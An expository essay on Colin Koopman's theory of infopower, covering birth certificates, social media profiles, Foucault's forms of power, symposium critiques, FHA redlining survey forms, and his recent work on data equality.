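Koopman ends his article by claiming that social media profiles shape people "in the very same ways" as birth certificates. He observes that Facebook asked users for their gender, family status and location, and required them to use their real names. In the symposium on his book (by Smith, Forestal and colleagues), he contrasts the Facebook profile, which steers users towards familiar categories such as gender and sexuality, with the personal homepages of the early web, whose owners did not have to consider those categories.

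The best parallel is the real-name rule for profiles, which, like a birth certificate, assumes that each person has exactly one proper name. Someone who uses one name at work and another among friends runs into that assumption. A company can enforce the rule more easily where a century of registration has given nearly everyone an official name and papers to prove it.

The gender field is less similar. Users fill it in themselves, and no school or passport office accepts a profile as proof. Changing the menu may also achieve less than Koopman hopes. A site could offer users dozens of genders and still sort them into two or three codes for advertisers without showing this on the screen.

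Profiles are better evidence than birth certificates for Koopman's claim about how people see themselves. Corey McCall objects in the symposium that the book neglects how much people *want* to be subjects of data, and measure their days in likes and retweets. Koopman replies that he meant to include this, and describes preteens who curate their online presence almost obsessively. Newborns have no such involvement with their birth certificates. A birth certificate can determine whether someone may marry or go to a certain school without affecting that person's self-image at all. The phrase "the very same ways" obscures this difference from profiles, which can dominate a teenager's self-image even if they have no legal force.

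### Were these records "information" at the time?

In the symposium *How We Became Our Data*, the philosopher Daniel Smith raises a doubt about the whole history in Koopman's book, and it applies to the article too. He suggests that birth certificates may look like information only because we have lived with computers. He takes the idea from Jorge Luis Borges, who wrote that Kafka's precursors look Kafkaesque only to people who have read Kafka. Smith adds that people recorded identity long before forms existed, through circumcision, scars and tattoos, and asks whether such marks are any less an exercise of "infopower", Koopman's name for power that works by formatting people.

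Koopman's reply is mostly about method. He responds to a different remark by Smith, that several forms of power can exist side by side, and defends studying particular practices closely rather than theorizing about society as a whole. He comes closest to addressing the objection when he says that information now seems universal and that he wants to ask how this "came to be true". This explains why he looks for origins, but not why he finds them in the early twentieth century, and it doesn't show whether the people who designed the forms thought of them as he does.

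The historical sources better answer the question of hindsight. In a 1915 report, Cressy Wilbur wrote that "the primary schedules upon which the data are collected must be uniform". He already thought of births as data, and the Census Bureau was already concerned with storing records and checking that they were complete. Hindsight has affected some of the vocabulary, though. The University of Oregon exhibit calls the volunteers' house-to-house survey an "information audit" and compares inches of shelving to gigabytes.

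Smith's point about older inscriptions is harder to dismiss. A tattoo can mark someone as a member of a group, but it does not record the same 33 answers about every child in a central file. Older civil registers are much closer to the standard birth certificate. England began national registration in the 1830s, and many European countries were well ahead of the United States. These precedents support the article, since they only move formatted data further back before 1948. They are more of a problem for the book, in which Koopman argues that a new kind of power took shape in the early twentieth century. He would need to explain what the standard certificate did to people that older registers did not, and his reply to Smith does not do so.

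## Is formatting a distinct kind of power, and what should critics of data do?

Koopman takes his method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who once described his work as a history of the ways "human beings are made subjects", a process he called subjectivation. A subject in this sense is both someone under the control of others and someone with an identity of their own. In his reply to Corey McCall in Syndicate's symposium, Koopman says officials enter a newborn's details into a dozen or so databases within a month. Years later the same person looks after those records to get a passport or a mortgage.

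### Foucault's three kinds of power

Foucault distinguished sovereign power, discipline and biopower. *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics* (Koopman 2018) compares them by their means, effects and targets, and adds infopower as a fourth.

| Power | Means | What it does | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign power | Violence, law, command | Forbids and permits | Legal citizens and enslaved people |
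| Discipline | Surveillance, examination, drill | Trains people to a norm | Individual bodies |
| Biopower | Statistics, demography, security | Regulates | Living populations |
| Infopower | Formats and forms | Fastens | Informational persons |

A ruler who orders lepers out of town on pain of death exercises sovereign power. Foucault contrasted this with how towns later dealt with plague, when officials gave everyone a fixed place and watched them closely. He saw these plague measures as the beginning of discipline. A health ministry that works out what share of the population it must vaccinate to stop an epidemic exercises biopower, and doesn't need to watch anyone in particular.

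Discipline and biopower both rely on norms. In discipline, a drill sergeant starts with a norm, such as the correct way to hold a rifle, and sorts recruits by how well they meet it. In biopower, a statistician uses measurements, such as death rates at different ages, to work out what is normal. Koopman thinks formats work differently, because they determine what can be recorded about a person whether or not anyone compares that person with a standard.

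### What does fastening add?

Koopman uses "fastening" to mean both that formats tie people down to their data and that they make things go faster. His simplest example is an email address, which ties its owner to a network of people who expect answers and makes answering them much quicker. A birth certificate ties its holder to one name and one date of birth, which lets a clerk deal with the holder in minutes. Formats mainly speed up how an organisation handles someone, which doesn't always benefit that person, since a bank can also refuse a loan faster.

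Foucault had already observed that disciplinary examinations produced "a whole mass of documents that capture and fix" people, and he mentioned statistics as a tool of biopower. Koopman replies that records only assisted these older powers, and that the same technique can serve different purposes in different settings. He thinks infopower became a power in its own right between 1913 and 1938, when officials began to expect standard records of everybody. He accepts that the new records also served the older powers. For example, the Census Bureau wanted birth certificates partly for population statistics, a tool of biopower.

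The newborn is Koopman's best case. Nobody can drill a baby to meet a norm, and the baby doesn't have to do anything for registration to take effect. The birth certificate also singles out one person, whereas biopower deals with populations. Social media profiles are a weaker case, because users learn to present themselves to please the people watching them, which looks a good deal like discipline. The last column of the table names the informational person as the target of infopower, but an informational person is by definition someone whom data partly constitutes, so the column adds no independent evidence that infopower differs from the other three kinds of power.

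### Do formats forbid things?

In his book, Koopman contrasts formats with a sovereign's prohibitions. Someone who doesn't fit a format, he writes, is "only consigned to either try again or go its own way". Jennifer Forestal doubts that the difference is so clear. In August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning to campus, but the website for ordering the test omitted some states, including Rhode Island and New Jersey, so students from those states could not comply. Until 2016, applicants could not continue with the Common Application, a form for applying to American colleges, without choosing "male" or "female". Forestal grants that such cases at least appear to be accidents, but they still shut people out.

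Forestal compares infopower with the tyranny of the majority that Alexis de Tocqueville described in his nineteenth-century study of American democracy. In Tocqueville's account, the majority leaves dissenters their lives and property but treats them as strangers, so people censor themselves to belong. She suggests that people now format themselves for the same reason.

Koopman concedes that a menu with two genders seems similar to a guard who admits only male heads of household, but he thinks the two kinds of power work differently. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he holds that sovereign power ultimately rests on physical violence, while a format works by specifying what shape data must take. He regards Tocqueville's account of tyranny as an early description of discipline. John Stuart Mill worried about a similar tyranny of opinion and recommended eccentricity as the remedy. Koopman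 points out that this remedy would be useless against a ruler who had already forbidden eccentricity.

Koopman also relies on his contrast between Facebook profiles and personal web pages. The contrast shows that some formats constrain people more than others, but it doesn't answer Forestal's question, which was whether that constraint differs from a prohibition.

The Virginia case supports Koopman better than his own example does. The university's rule about tests was an ordinary prohibition, since it could turn away anyone who broke it. But the website determined who could not obey the rule, and presumably nobody at the university wanted to keep out students from New Jersey. Unlike a sovereign's ban, which someone intends, a format can exclude people without anyone having decided to exclude them.

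But if the test had been optional, the missing states would have been only a nuisance. People can "go their own way" only when no rule makes the form compulsory, and such rules apply to most of the documents Koopman writes about. Louisiana's courts, for example, needed both a record of race and a ban on interracial marriage to annul the Sunseri marriage. So infopower may be distinct, but much of its force comes from other powers. Koopman can accept this, because he wants separate concepts partly to study how different powers exploit each other.

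### Did Koopman test Foucault's concepts?

In the same symposium, Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson, another genealogist in Foucault's tradition, worries about how Koopman draws these distinctions. He separates infopower from Foucault's three powers mainly by comparing definitions, but he uses history to separate it from more recent alternatives, such as Gilles Deleuze's "control power" and Bernard Harcourt's "expository power", saying that neither writer looks far enough into the past. Erlenbusch-Anderson asks whether Foucault's concepts need the same historical treatment, since he developed them from particular times and places that did not include the United States in the 1920s. If Koopman merely distinguishes infopower from discipline, he may be assuming that discipline operated there too, and genealogists are supposed to investigate such assumptions.

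Koopman answers that he needed both definitions and history. He says that while writing the book he kept asking whether discipline or biopower would explain the records, and found that they explained some aspects but left out many of the most important ones. His reply gives no example of a record that discipline fails to explain. He also thinks scholars may provisionally assume that one of Foucault's concepts fits a new case until somebody studies it. Erlenbusch-Anderson herself puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that Koopman adds little to Foucault. Daniele Lorenzini, in the review *How we became our data*, is already persuaded that infopower cannot be reduced to the three older forms of power.

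### Do people want to be recorded?

Lorenzini thinks Koopman neglects desire. He writes that formats, "by fastening us to our data, also fasten us to our desires", and he wants to combine Koopman's history with a history of people as desiring subjects. McCall makes a similar complaint and finds a precedent in Foucault's work on the *lettres de cachet* of pre-revolutionary France. These were petitions in which ordinary people asked the authorities to act against someone who had wronged them, often a relative. The petitioners wanted help, and in asking for it they put their private quarrels into the police archives.

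Koopman agrees that people play an active part in becoming subjects of data, but he prefers to describe what they do rather than what they want. A well-drilled soldier, for example, drills well whether or not he wants to. Koopman says he doesn't know whether academics desire their carefully organised CVs, and he doesn't see why a history of data has to settle this. He calls the role of desire an empirical question and leaves it to future research.

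This is a reasonable answer for explaining how formats take hold, since a birth certificate has the same legal effect whether or not a person wants it. It is less satisfactory for people who want to change a format. Users who resent a profile's categories may campaign against them, but others may enjoy being counted and defend the profile even when it harms them. McCall therefore thinks resistance has to include new habits as well as new designs, and mentions apps that limit screen time. Koopman nearly concedes this when he wonders whether desire explains why people are so attached to technologies that treat them unjustly.

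### What should media scholars study?

If Koopman is right, media scholars should ask who designed a system's fields and categories, as well as who can speak through it. That means asking which fields are compulsory, what happens to an answer that doesn't fit, and which other databases copy the result. In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman (2021) cites Rena Bivens and Oliver Haimson's work on gender menus in social media as an example of such research.

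Some of the burdens can be measured. Koopman suggests adding up the hours women spend changing their names in official records after marriage or divorce, and subtracting the hours men spend. The difference would show how unequally the work falls, but not how much of that inequality comes from the format, because the custom of wives taking their husbands' names also contributes.

Koopman thinks critics of data have concentrated too much on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that process data. He cites Niklaus Wirth's 1976 computer science textbook, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. An algorithm can work only on data that already have some structure, so anyone who studies the politics of algorithms has a reason to study formats too. He adds that "algorithm" has become a loose name for all data technology, which makes formats easy to forget.

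Koopman now supports this argument with Shannon's measure, saying that a user who answers from a menu of two options provides less information than one who has three or thirty. This is true if all the answers are equally likely: two options then give 1 bit and thirty give about 4.9. But the number of options sets only the maximum. If 98% of users choose the same answer from a menu of three and the rest divide evenly between the other two, an answer gives only about 0.16 bits on average. The example also fits poorly with his earlier article, where he faulted Shannon for taking the set of possible messages for granted.

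Koopman hopes that people who cannot program will find formats easier to contest than algorithms, and a German case offers some support. Hasberg (2019) recounts in *From Foucauldian Biopower to Infopower and Energopower* that the constitutional court ruled that a choice of two genders violated individual rights, and the government then added a third option to identity documents. Employers now advertise jobs as "m/w/d", for male, female and diverse. The change thus spread well beyond identity documents, but it took a constitutional court ruling to bring it about.

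Koopman calls resistance the least developed part of his book. Hasberg notes that Koopman leaves it to others to decide whether we should be fastened in the ways he describes. Daniel Smith asks whether a politics of formats would mean designing alternatives, jamming the existing formats or fighting formatting altogether. Koopman holds that all data have some format, so the last option could only mean refusing to be recorded.

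Redesigning a format also leaves open who owns the data it collects. A company can add as many options as its users ask for and still keep everything they enter. *Infopower and the Ideology of Extraction*, an essay that engages with Koopman's work, opens with the labour organiser Adam Conover's remark that technology companies see data as an oil field and want to be the only ones pumping it.

### How did a race code become a refused mortgage?

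Koopman's 2021 article applies his theory to redlining, the practice of withholding mortgages from neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency founded in the 1930s, guaranteed mortgages and so had great influence over who could get one. Koopman uses the agency's manuals to reconstruct how racial data entered its decisions.

The data came from surveys. A 1935 manual from the FHA and the Works Progress Administration told surveyors to complete a "Form B" for every dwelling, with up to 29 items of data. In Box N, they had to mark the household's race as "White", "Negro" or "Other". If anyone in the household other than a servant was not white, they had to classify the whole household by that person's race.

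This rule could change the apparent make-up of a street. For example, a street might have 20 households of five people each, of which 18 are all white, one is all Black, and one has one Black member and four white members. Six of the 100 residents (6%) would be Black, but the survey would record two of the 20 households (10%) as Black. The form had no way to record that a family had both Black and white members.

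Appraisers could then look up the racial composition of an area in a map or table instead of surveying it themselves. In its 1938 *Underwriting Manual*, the FHA told them to investigate whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a property and to predict whether such groups would move in. Their answers affected the score for the property's location, and the appraisal form combined that score with others by simple arithmetic. The FHA denied guarantees in Black and integrated neighbourhoods.

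The appraisals also helped to make themselves true, which the sociologist Rose Helper described in 1969 as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Buyers, sellers and estate agents took the official valuations into account, so prices tended to move as the appraisers had predicted, and lenders could believe they were only following the market.

Koopman does not claim that the prejudice began with the form. Frederick Babcock's textbook *The Appraisal of Real Estate* had already taught in 1924 that "racial and religious factors" affected the value of homes, and Babcock was the FHA's chief underwriter just over ten years later. Koopman objects that political theorists explain redlining only through institutions. Elizabeth Anderson, who argues for racial integration, and Jonathan Kaplan and Andrew Valls, who argue for reparations, all base their arguments on what the federal government did. Koopman sees the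 appeal of this approach, because it makes clear who was to blame, but he also wants to explain how ordinary professionals could exclude people by race on a huge scale simply by following a procedure.

The manuals are good evidence of that procedure but weaker evidence of its results, since they record what officials told surveyors and appraisers to do, and the article does not connect any particular Form B to a refused mortgage.

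Koopman also argues that formats are political even apart from what algorithms and institutions later do with the data. He compares them to guns, which are political because they are so effective for killing and so useless for most other things. The race box doesn't fit this comparison well, because anyone who wants to prove that a bank turns away Black applicants also needs a record of their race. The rule about mixed households fits better, because it seems to have been useful only to people who thought that one Black resident changed the character of a home.

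### From formats to equality

Koopman's two most recent works on data, both from 2025, deal with education. In *Artificing intelligence*, published in *AI & Society*, he accepts that machines can be intelligent but questions the assumption that intelligence alone will help solve moral and political problems. He argues that Lewis Terman and other psychologists designed tests to measure intelligence separately from moral traits, and spread them through schools in the 1920s. He thinks this made Alan Turing's later work on machine intelligence possible and eventually led to "today's amoral AI", which can pass tests of intelligence and still discriminate.

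In *Data Equals*, Koopman tries to describe what a better format would be like, a question his histories had mostly left open. He argues that people should enter data systems on equal terms, in addition to having algorithms measure their data by the same standard, because the data may already have a structure that hides or worsens inequality. One chapter title sums up equal treatment as "equitable entry + fair processing", and another proposes "format anatomies" as a method for dissecting data.

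Suppose a college uses an algorithm to rank scholarship applicants by the clubs and competitions they list on a form. The algorithm may score every list by the same rule, so the processing is fair. But if the form has no space for a paid job or for looking after a younger brother, a student who spends every afternoon on those things will have an almost empty record. The college can't correct this by adjusting the algorithm, because the form didn't collect the necessary information.

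Equal entry gives critics a reason to object to a format even if everyone can fill it in and the algorithm is unbiased. It doesn't determine how many spaces the college should add, or how to compare a job with a chess prize. In *Becoming Data Equals*, a review of the book, Botes (2026) calls Koopman's agenda for designing data "predominantly conceptual", but finds his democratic theory of data infrastructure a compelling contribution.
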